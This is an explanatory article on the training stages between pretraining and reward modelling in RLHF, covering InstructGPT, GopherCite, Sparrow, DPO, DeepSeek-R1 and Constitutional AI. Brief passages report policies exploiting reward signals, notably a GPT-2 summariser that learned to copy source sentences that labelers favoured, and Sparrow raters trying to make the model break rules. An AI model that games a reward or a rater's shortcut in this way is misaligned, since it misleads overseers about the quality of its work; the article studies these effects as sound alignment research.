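# Fine-tuning stages before reward modelling in reinforcement learning from human feedback

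## What are the stages between pretraining and reward modelling for?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns from their comparisons to score answers. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Before these steps, developers usually fine-tune the language model at least once. The fine-tuned model writes the answers that people compare, and later models often start from its weights.

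The standard example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3 and described in January 2022. InstructGPT is old and small by today's standards, but in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) still treats its training recipe as the foundation of modern practice, to which developers have since added more stages and far more data.

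### From predicting text to answering a prompt

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the loss that pretraining minimises, which one can write as

$$L_{\text{pre}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{k} \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})\right]$$

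Here $s$ is a text of $k$ tokens from the corpus $D$, and $p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to token $s_t$ given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the tokens that come next in the text.

The most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer to it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, includes an example in which the prompt defines serendipity as the happy occurrence of events by chance and asks for a sentence that uses the word. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, wrote three new definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same request for a sentence. This is a plausible continuation of a vocabulary worksheet, but it doesn't answer the request. Jan Leike, who then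 led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation for another case in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that if someone asks GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it might turn to theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is guessing at a pattern from some random webpage.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss and changes the text. The developer collects pairs of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, and minimises

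$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the target answer, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The loss is summed over the answer tokens only. Lambert explains that developers mask out the prompt tokens so that the model uses them as context but does not learn to write users' questions.

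For the serendipity prompt, one of OpenAI's hired labelers wrote the target answer: "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." A demonstration is an answer like this one, which a person or another model provides for the model in training to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues trained on 12,725 prompts with demonstrations. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the prompts themselves, and customers had submitted the other 1,430 to an earlier model. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3 because it did not follow them well, so labelers had to write the first instructions before the project could collect them from customers.

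OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that InstructGPT's training mostly brought out abilities that the pretrained model already had. The whole procedure, including reinforcement learning, used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which left little room to teach anything new. Lambert holds a similar view but limits it to recipes that train the model only lightly after pretraining. He estimates that DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025, spent about 5% of its compute after pretraining, and that share has been growing. OpenAI's view still seems right for SFT like InstructGPT's, which used some thousands of short answers, in that this stage mainly teaches the model that a request calls for an answer and what an answer looks like.

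### From comparisons to a reward

Liu and colleagues give several reasons not to stop there and simply write more demonstrations. Good answers are slow and expensive to write, and a fixed set of them becomes outdated when users want something different. There is also rarely one correct response when judging politeness, tone or harmlessness. People often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one.

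Labelers therefore move from writing answers to judging them. For the serendipity prompt, a labeler would now compare several sentences written by models. In InstructGPT, labelers saw between four and nine answers per prompt, rated each on a scale from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, which makes 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts, 26,584 of them from customers, therefore produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

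To turn comparisons into scores, nearly everyone starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The further one answer's score lies above the other's, the more often people will prefer it. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives 88%. A probability makes sense here because people disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

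The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. Where the old layer produced probabilities for the next token, the new one outputs a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for a prompt and a complete answer. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over prompts:

$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

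The sum covers all pairs of answers from one ranking, where the labeler ranked $y_w$ above $y_l$. The loss falls as the reward model scores $y_w$ further above $y_l$. It depends only on the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score does not change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, which is the language model in its new role as the thing to improve. The objective is

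$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The policy should write answers that score well without making them much more likely than they were under a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that distance. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, so an answer that is a thousand times more likely under the policy than under the reference model loses about 0.14 points of reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, and a policy that moves far enough from its starting point will produce answers that the reward model scores too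 highly.

This last step needs prompts but no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,144 prompts, all from customers. The serendipity prompt came from a labeler, so it cannot have been among them, and the example continues here with a similar request from a customer. Lambert points out that the paper does not document whether prompts recurred across stages. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training code subtracts the penalty. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, which keeps each update small, then adjusts the weights. The researchers ran 256,000 such episodes. They also mixed in ordinary pretraining text, because without it the models got worse at some standard language tests.

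The finished 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT did what the serendipity prompt asked. It restated the definition and then told a story about a woman named Lori who moved to a new city and stumbled on the perfect job. The reply is several times as long as the labeler's demonstration.

### Four jobs for the fine-tuned model

InstructGPT used more than one model for the four roles that diagrams of this pipeline usually show as arrows from a single fine-tuned model.

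| Job | What it involves | Which model held it in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Writes the answers that people compare | Mostly SFT models, plus some policies that had already been through reinforcement learning |
| Starting weights of the reward model | Provides the network that learns to score answers | A 6-billion-parameter GPT-3, fine-tuned on public language datasets |
| Starting weights of the policy | Provides the network that reinforcement learning changes | GPT-3 after two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in |
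| Reference model | Stays frozen and fixes the point from which the KL penalty measures distance | The same two-pass model |

The table's row on the reward model conflicts with the main text of the paper, where Ouyang and colleagues start the reward model from the SFT model. The row follows their appendix, where they explain that the choice was "mostly for historical reasons" and that starting from GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. They report no figures for that comparison. It is limited evidence that the choice of starting point mattered little at their scale.

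The paper uses different SFT models for evaluation and for the policy's starting point. The researchers trained the evaluated models on the demonstrations 16 times over and chose among them by reward-model score, which favours models that already give good answers. For the policy's starting point, they trained separate models and looked for low loss on both the demonstrations and pretraining text. This criterion also helps preserve what the model knew before fine-tuning, which matters if a long stretch of reinforcement learning is still to come.

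The best SFT model may not suit every job, because the jobs have different requirements. Labelers can only express a preference if the generator's answers differ, and their judgements are most useful if the answers resemble those the policy will write later, because the reward model will have to score those. The reward model's starting network must take in an answer and represent what is good or bad about it, but it need not write well.

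The starting policy must produce good answers at least occasionally. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a search agent whose queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat and the agent couldn't learn. After a short SFT pass over a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, and the agent began to learn with the same reward function. That reward came from a mechanical check rather than human comparisons, but the same problem can arise with a reward model. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt earn the same score, training has no basis for favouring one answer over another.

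The reference role places yet another demand on the SFT model. If an answer has almost no probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the logarithm in the objective becomes large and heavily penalizes the policy for making that answer common. A reference model that produces one polished type of answer therefore holds the policy close to that type, even where the reward model would score something else higher. The same narrowness would leave a labeler with four to nine near-copies to rank. Training an SFT model until its average answer is as good as possible may therefore improve the model but make it less useful for the next stage. How often that happens in practice is an empirical question, but the conflict follows from how the model's jobs fit together.

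One solution is to split these jobs between models, which recent recipes do much more than InstructGPT did. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, RLHF comes after SFT and several rounds of reinforcement learning on other tasks. The policy starts from a checkpoint just trained as a search agent, and an existing outside reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, provides the scores. The developers collected no new human labels. Their SFT model therefore wasn't used to write answers for comparison or to initialize a reward model, and the policy had a good deal of further training between SFT and RLHF.

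### Which kinds of training belong here

An intermediate stage is any training between pretraining and reward modelling. The most familiar kind is SFT on demonstrations, and the resulting model can be used in any of the four roles.

Preferred-answer fine-tuning uses the same loss, but its targets are model-written answers that people approved or preferred to alternatives. Human judgement therefore enters the training before a reward model exists, though only through the answers people kept, since the loss leaves out the rejected ones.

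Context distillation needs no target answers from people. The developer writes a long prompt that makes the model behave better, such as sample conversations with a helpful assistant. The developer then trains the model to give the same next-token probabilities without the prompt as it did with it. The resulting model can serve as a generator or as the starting point of a policy, much like an SFT model.

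Preference model pretraining prepares only the reward model, which is also called a preference model. The reward model first trains on a large set of existing comparisons, such as votes on answers in online forums, and then on comparisons that people made for the project. InstructGPT's reward model also trained first on other data, nine public datasets of questions and inferences, but these contained correct answers rather than preferences.

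The order of stages is clearest in the first round of training, but production systems seldom go through only one. Ouyang and colleagues noted that one can keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy and use them to train a new reward model. Lambert writes that by 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude involve many rounds of training. In such a pipeline, a fine-tuning stage may come after one reward model and before another, and the earlier reward model can help choose the answers used for fine-tuning.

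## Can people compare answers from a pretrained model without this step?

Labelers could compare answers from a pretrained model without fine-tuning, but the usual objection is that too few of the answers would attempt the task. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a paper on an RLHF toolkit, calls SFT an important prerequisite for RLHF because a pretrained model is very unlikely to follow a user's instructions without it. Some recent models still behave this way. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of the pretrained 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3, which treats an instruction as text to complete.

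### How many pairs contain one good answer?

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers is acceptable and that a labeler sees two answers sampled independently. The chance that exactly one of them is acceptable is

$$P(\text{one good, one bad}) = 2p(1-p)$$

If 2% of answers are acceptable, about 4% of pairs are mixed, with one good and one bad answer, and 96% contain two bad answers. If half of the answers are acceptable, half of the pairs are mixed. To get 1,000 mixed pairs, a developer would need about 25,500 comparisons at 2% but only 2,000 at 50%. Showing more answers per prompt helps somewhat. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine answers at once, and at 2%, a set of nine would include at least one acceptable answer 17% of the time.

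The 2% figure is illustrative, and a labeler can still prefer one failure to another. For the serendipity prompt, one list of definitions might be more accurate than another. But a reward model trained on such comparisons would learn what makes a good list of definitions, although it would later have to score sentences about Margaret and Tom. The share of mixed pairs also falls when most answers are acceptable, to 18% at $p = 0.9$, but this matters less because labelers are then mostly choosing between good answers, and RLHF needs those judgements.

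According to the calculation, $p$ needs to be higher. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is one way to raise it, but a suitable task or a good prompt may also be enough.

### Comparing GPT-2's answers

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied RLHF to GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters. In its style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt by 24 tokens, and labelers picked the most positive or most vividly descriptive of four continuations. Pretraining already teaches a model to continue text, so nearly every sample was an attempt at the task. The researchers had first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books, but they gave it no demonstrations of cheerful or vivid writing. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 comparisons produced a model whose continuations labelers preferred to the earlier model's 88% of the time for positive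 sentiment and 86% for description. Using 20,000 comparisons made little difference.

Summarising was harder. The researchers added "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often introduces a summary, to the end of a news article or Reddit post, and GPT-2 continued the text. Using 60,000 human labels, they ran reinforcement learning on GPT-2 itself and on a copy fine-tuned on human-written summaries. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives the results below. A novel sentence is one that does not appear in the source text. The researchers themselves judged accuracy, using 30 summaries from each data set.

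| Model | Novel sentences, CNN/Daily Mail | Novel sentences, TL;DR (Reddit) | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2, then reinforcement learning | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| SFT | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Without supervised fine-tuning first, the policy learned to copy almost every sentence in its news summaries from the article. When it was fine-tuned first and then trained with the same amount of human feedback, most of the sentences were not copied.

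Ziegler and colleagues suggest an explanation for the copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before any fine-tuning, and its copied sentences were accurate, while most of its summaries were not. Labelers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying, so they preferred the copies, and reinforcement learning made copying more common. On this account, people could compare the pretrained model's answers, but most of the acceptable ones were copied.

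Labelers preferred the copying policy to the one with a supervised start on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, but the policy with a supervised start scored higher on both data sets on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries. The researchers also disagreed with their labelers, who preferred the copying policy's summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news. The researchers suspected that labelers were saving time by checking whether a summary copied the source. The supervised start therefore seems to have kept the policy from exploiting this shortcut, but it also preserved the policy's tendency to paraphrase badly.

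Each policy supplied new answers for labelers to compare during its own training, so the runs differed in their comparison data as well as their starting weights and don't cleanly isolate the effect of the weights. The researchers also found that results varied considerably between training runs, and they could not afford many repeats with human labelers. Still, the gap in copying is very large, especially on news articles.

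### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A longer prompt can make a pretrained model attempt a much wider range of tasks. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful assistant before the user's message, so the most likely continuation was another helpful reply. Two of the researchers at Anthropic wrote the conversations, 4,600 words in all, without tuning them for any test. When people later compared models of different sizes, the researchers excluded models without a prompt because those models would be very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of a turn.

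The prompt has a running cost. The model must process it for every conversation, and it filled more than half of a context window of 8,192 tokens. Askell and colleagues therefore used context distillation to train its effect into the weights, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the fixed prompt, $p_0$ is the original model, $p_\theta$ is the model in training, and $X$ is text from a large corpus, such as the pretraining data. The loss measures how far the predictions of $p_\theta$ without the prompt differ from those of $p_0$ with the prompt before each passage.

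Fine-tuning directly on the 14 conversations would be simpler than context distillation, but it raises the probability of the conversations themselves rather than of the text that would follow them. The researchers give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on the list does not give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, although it will pick up the counting pattern if the sequence continues. An assistant needs the effect of context distillation, since it should reply as if it had just read the conversations rather than write similar ones. Distillation also trains on a large corpus, so it avoids overfitting to the 14 examples.

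Distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt. People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, which the researchers treat as weak evidence of a small loss. Distillation's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning on the conversations also became much smaller when the researchers added a short prompt after either kind of training. Prompting depends on having a capable model. On coding tests, the long prompt made small models worse but helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

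DeepMind used a prompted model to start collecting human feedback for Sparrow, a dialogue agent that could look up evidence on the web (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). The researchers gave Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters, a hand-written example of good dialogue without changing its weights. Raters chose the best of several possible replies, and in a separate task they tried to make the model break a particular rule. The researchers trained reward models on both kinds of data and used improved models in later rounds. The prompted model often broke their rules on helpfulness and correctness, but people could still usefully judge its replies.

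Sparrow therefore shows that people can compare replies from a pretrained model, even in open-ended dialogue, if the model is large enough and has a good prompt. It is less clear that such a model is as good a starting point for the rest of RLHF as one fine-tuned on demonstrations. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review, concludes that the evidence does not establish that prompting is equivalent to this fine-tuning, and cites studies in which starting from demonstrations gave significant improvements.

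### Reinforcement learning from a pretrained model

Since 2025, several groups have skipped SFT for the policy as well. Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, writes that skipping it has had a "negligible negative impact on the final performance" of reasoning models. Cai offers no experiment of his own, and the best-known evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the developers say they skipped SFT because they thought human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover.

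They did use a prompt. A short template described a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a user's question and then answers it. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program rewarded an answer for a correct final result and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The training algorithm then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

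Training makes answers with positive $A_i$ more likely and those with negative $A_i$ less likely. If all 16 answers in a group receive the same reward, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Pretrained models differ in how readily they answer questions instead of just continuing the text. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to models from three families and used GPT-4o-mini to classify each response as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and DeepSeek's template made it answer more. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every question without a template. The researchers suspect that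 pretraining on joined questions and answers had already made the Qwen2.5 models similar to models that had been through SFT.

The wrong template can also lower a model's scores. One Qwen2.5 mathematics model averaged 38.2% on five benchmarks with no template and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's developers report that even DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on some web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. A model that skips the SFT stage may therefore still have learned from examples of good answers.

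### Why checkable tasks are easier

R1-Zero's training could work with a low success rate because answers were easy to check. If 2% of answers are correct, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one correct answer, so the model can still learn from many of the questions. At 512 answers per step, the whole run involved about 5.3 million answers. A program can check that many, but in RLHF people have to read the answers, including the failures, and Ziegler and colleagues had 60,000 human labels for each of their main summarisers.

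Reinforcement learning from human feedback also relies on a reward model to predict human preferences, and that model may score a trained policy's answers inaccurately if it learned only from a pretrained model's answers. A program that compares a final number with the answer key works equally well on both sets of answers. For this reason, Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that training with such checks can omit the KL penalty.

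DeepSeek's developers avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because they had seen policies exploit them in long training runs. They also left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because proofs are hard to verify. *DeepSeek-R1* describes dependable rewards as hard to construct for tasks such as writing. For these tasks, the developers used human annotation to create supervised data and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps. R1-Zero is strong evidence that SFT is unnecessary for learning to solve problems with checkable answers, but much weaker evidence about learning what people like.

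### What the cold start was for

R1-Zero's answers had faults that its reward did not penalise. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the part meant for the user gave only the final result. The model was also trained only on reasoning tasks, so it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

DeepSeek therefore began the training of its next model, DeepSeek-R1, with SFT on thousands of long worked answers, a stage it called a cold start. The raw material came from R1-Zero. The developers sampled several answers to each question and kept the correct, readable ones. DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company, then improved the wording and translated the reasoning into the language of the question. People also rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style and checked further rewrites made by a model. The next stage of reinforcement learning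 added a reward for keeping to one language. Further rounds of training followed, but the early checkpoints already show the main trade-off:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After the cold start | After the next reinforcement learning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval (following explicit instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |
| ArenaHard (user preference) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 |
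| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |

The cold start brought large gains in instruction following and estimated user preference, while mathematics scores fell and then mostly recovered. Cai's claim fits the AIME results but not the measures closest to RLHF's purpose. The comparison does not isolate the effect of SFT, because the language reward also slightly reduced performance and the training runs differed in other ways.

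Sources give different reasons for the cold start. The developers call it "primarily product-driven" and say they wanted to improve users' experience. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the report as also claiming better performance than R1-Zero, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes the stage as a way to reduce instability early in reinforcement learning. The benchmark results best fit the product motive, because they show better performance than R1-Zero in programming but not in mathematics.

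### When skipping SFT fails, and when SFT does harm

Other experiments show that a pretrained model needs some initial success even when a program can check its answers. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained many pretrained models directly with reinforcement learning and found that training failed if the problems were too hard for the model to explore. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) started reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved during SFT. From the checkpoint at 21% of the SFT steps, the reward stayed at zero throughout reinforcement learning. From the one at 43%, two of the three task setups began to work. In *ACLArena* (2026), search agents produced fewer validly formatted outputs and more truncated ones when reinforcement learning began without SFT. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls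 SFT essential when a model cannot efficiently produce enough successful samples.

If the model already succeeds often enough, poor demonstrations can make it worse. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) describes a model for questions about videos that scored 66.1, 71.2 and 56.4 on three benchmarks after reinforcement learning alone, but 61.7, 64.3 and 53.5 when SFT on written-out reasoning came first. The researchers attribute the lower scores to low-quality reasoning in the demonstrations. *ASTER* (2026) reports that a cold start gave no advantage when its demonstrations made little use of tools, because the model then used tools for shallow checks. A curated set of demonstrations gave the best results.

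In *SPEAR* (2026), some SFT improved results, but too much made them worse. The best result came from using about 30% of the training data for SFT and the rest for reinforcement learning. More SFT also left less data for reinforcement learning, so the decline may have had more than one cause. These three experiments provide little evidence about models that have only been pretrained. ASTER's starting model had already been trained for reasoning, and the other two experiments used Qwen models that may have had similar training.

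The closest test for RLHF is in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both with and without SFT. The models acquired chat abilities even without SFT, so the starting policy for open-ended conversation does not strictly need demonstrations. But a reward model rather than people scored the answers, so the experiment does not show whether people could have trained a reward model by comparing the pretrained models' answers.

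*RLSR* (2025) also replaces SFT with reinforcement learning, and it reports better results on instruction-following benchmarks. Its reward measures how close the model's answer is in meaning to a human-written one by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The model can therefore explore different wordings instead of learning one answer token by token, but people still have to write the demonstrations.

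## Which answers is the model trained on, and who chooses them?

A developer who fine-tunes a model before collecting comparisons needs target answers. People can write these, or a model can write many candidates and people can choose which to keep. In the open recipes of 2025 and 2026, models write most of the answers and do much of the choosing.

### When people write the answers

Hired labelers wrote InstructGPT's first training answers. With this method, the developer makes most of the choices before anyone writes an answer, by deciding whom to hire and what to tell them. Each prompt usually has one answer, so the developer can't pick the best of several, and a careless answer counts as much in the loss as a good one.

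The main advantage of training on human-written answers is that a person can write an answer the model would almost never produce. But the writer's skill limits what the model can learn by imitation. A labeler who writes dull poems will teach the model to write dull poems, even if they can tell a good poem from a bad one.

Existing human-written data is cheaper, but it may not fit the task. DeepMind had this problem with GopherCite, a model that answers a question and quotes a passage from a web page as evidence. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) first made targets by putting fields from Natural Questions, a public set of questions with marked answers, into a template. The resulting models were poor, and their answers lacked variety. The researchers saw hiring people to write demonstrations as standard but expensive,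 so they had a model write the answers instead.

### When people approve a model's answers

Gopher, a pretrained model with 280 billion parameters, generated the candidate answers. The researchers took questions from Natural Questions and from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations, and retrieved web pages with Google Search. They prompted Gopher with a few worked examples and sampled tens of thousands of answers, each with a quotation.

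Paid raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater, without outside knowledge, that the whole answer was true. The researchers fine-tuned Gopher only on the answers that met both criteria, about 5,000. If "tens of thousands" means between 20,000 and 100,000, they kept between 5% and 25% of the candidates.

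Raters saw the answers in pairs and also marked which one they preferred, so the same work produced comparisons for the reward model. An answer that failed the checks could still be useful for training the reward model, as the worse answer in a pair.

The researchers also selected the raters. A contractor could contribute training data only after agreeing with the researchers' preferences on 85% of a set of test questions. In effect, the contractors applied the researchers' judgement to far more answers than the researchers could have read.

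A small set of examples was enough to teach the format. After only 60 training steps, the model quoted its source word for word about 75% of the time on new questions. But the checks covered only what the researchers had asked about. A quotation can support an answer convincingly and still be wrong. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, the finished GopherCite sometimes quoted misleading evidence, even from authoritative sources. That version had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning data may not be the only cause.

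### When people pick the better reply

Sparrow's developers fine-tuned it on replies from both of its rating tasks. When raters picked the best of several replies, the developers trained on only that reply. When raters tried to make the model break a rule, the developers kept the model's turns only if raters had judged the dialogue at least "good" and the model had not broken the rule, so these dialogues showed it resisting attacks.

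Some of the replies that Glaese and colleagues collected came from earlier versions of Sparrow that reward models had already shaped, so not all of this recipe comes before the first reward model.

The fine-tuned model broke rules less often under attack than the prompted model, and the developers found it a better starting point for reinforcement learning. However, its use of evidence did not show the same improvement. When each model could decide whether to search the web, raters found 57% of the fine-tuned model's replies with evidence both plausible and supported, against 70% for the prompted model. The two models may have offered evidence on different questions, so the gap is only suggestive. It could arise if raters often preferred replies for reasons other than their quotations. In Sparrow, a preferred reply only had to be chosen over the alternatives, whereas GopherCite's raters had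 to approve the quotation before an answer could become a target.

Similarly, Glaese and colleagues suspected that some raters had picked rule-breaking replies without realising it, because many of those who chose between replies had never done the rule-checking task.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses preferred answers as targets, but for a different reason. DPO trains a policy on comparisons without training a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and show that a reward $r$ and the best policy for it, $\pi_r$, satisfy

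$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. That difference then depends on the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Training can therefore adjust the policy until these ratios match people's choices, but this requires a suitable reference model.

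The natural choice is the SFT model that wrote the answers. Someone who reuses a public set of comparisons may not have that model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise making a substitute by fine-tuning on the preferred answers $y_w$:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w) \sim D}\big[\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

This step is ordinary SFT with the winning answers as targets. "Direct Preference Optimization" justifies it as a way to reduce distribution shift, the gap between the model that produced the answers and the reference model that DPO uses. If the reference were an unmodified pretrained model, both answers in a comparison might be very unlikely under it, and DPO would start far from the kind of text that people had judged. Fine-tuning on the winning answers narrows this gap but cannot close it, because the original model also wrote the losing answers, which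 are not used until the DPO stage.

### The better of two bad answers

Choosing by preference always produces a winner, even when every answer is bad. Let $p$ again be the share of acceptable answers, and suppose that labelers always pick an acceptable answer when they see one. If they see $K$ independent answers, the chance that the winner is still unacceptable is

$$P(\text{bad winner}) = (1-p)^K$$

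When $p = 30\%$ of the model's answers are acceptable, the winner is unacceptable in 49% of pairs and 24% of sets of four. When $p = 2\%$, the winner is unacceptable in 92% of sets of four. Fine-tuning on the winners raises the probability of all of them, including the unacceptable ones.

The same comparisons do less damage in reward modelling, where the reward model learns from a pair of bad answers only that one is less bad. But SFT trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, regardless of the answer it was compared with.

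An absolute threshold solves this problem because each answer must pass on its own merits. GopherCite's two checks are thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's FeedME also used one, fine-tuning models on samples that labelers had given the top score, and DeepSeek's cold start kept only answers that were correct and readable. Sparrow used a threshold for the adversarial dialogues but only a preference for the rest. Its raters also marked comparisons in which every reply was poor, and the developers used these marks to push those replies' reward-model scores below zero. They do not list the marks among the filters for fine-tuning, although dropping those comparisons would have been a simple way to add a threshold.

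A threshold also depends on accurate raters, especially when good answers are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are acceptable, and raters approve 90% of these but also 5% of the rest. They keep 90 good answers and 45 bad ones, so a third of the targets are bad even though the raters seldom make mistakes. GopherCite's screening of raters therefore seems sensible, given how few of Gopher's candidates passed.

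Another drawback of selection is that it drops prompts when none of their answers pass. These tend to be the hard prompts, so the approved set contains too many questions that the model could already answer. People can write demonstrations for the missing prompts, where demonstrations have the greatest advantage over selection.

### Revising an answer instead of discarding it

A developer can also have a model repair its bad answers. Anthropic described such a method, Constitutional AI, in December 2022. In the first stage, which is supervised, the researchers gave prompts meant to provoke harmful answers to a model already trained to be helpful. They then asked the model to criticise its answer in light of a written principle and rewrite the answer to remove the problem. They repeated these two steps with principles drawn at random from a list.

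In one of their examples, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the revision advises against breaking in because that would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers. They added ordinary answers from the original helpful model so that the new model would stay useful on harmless requests.

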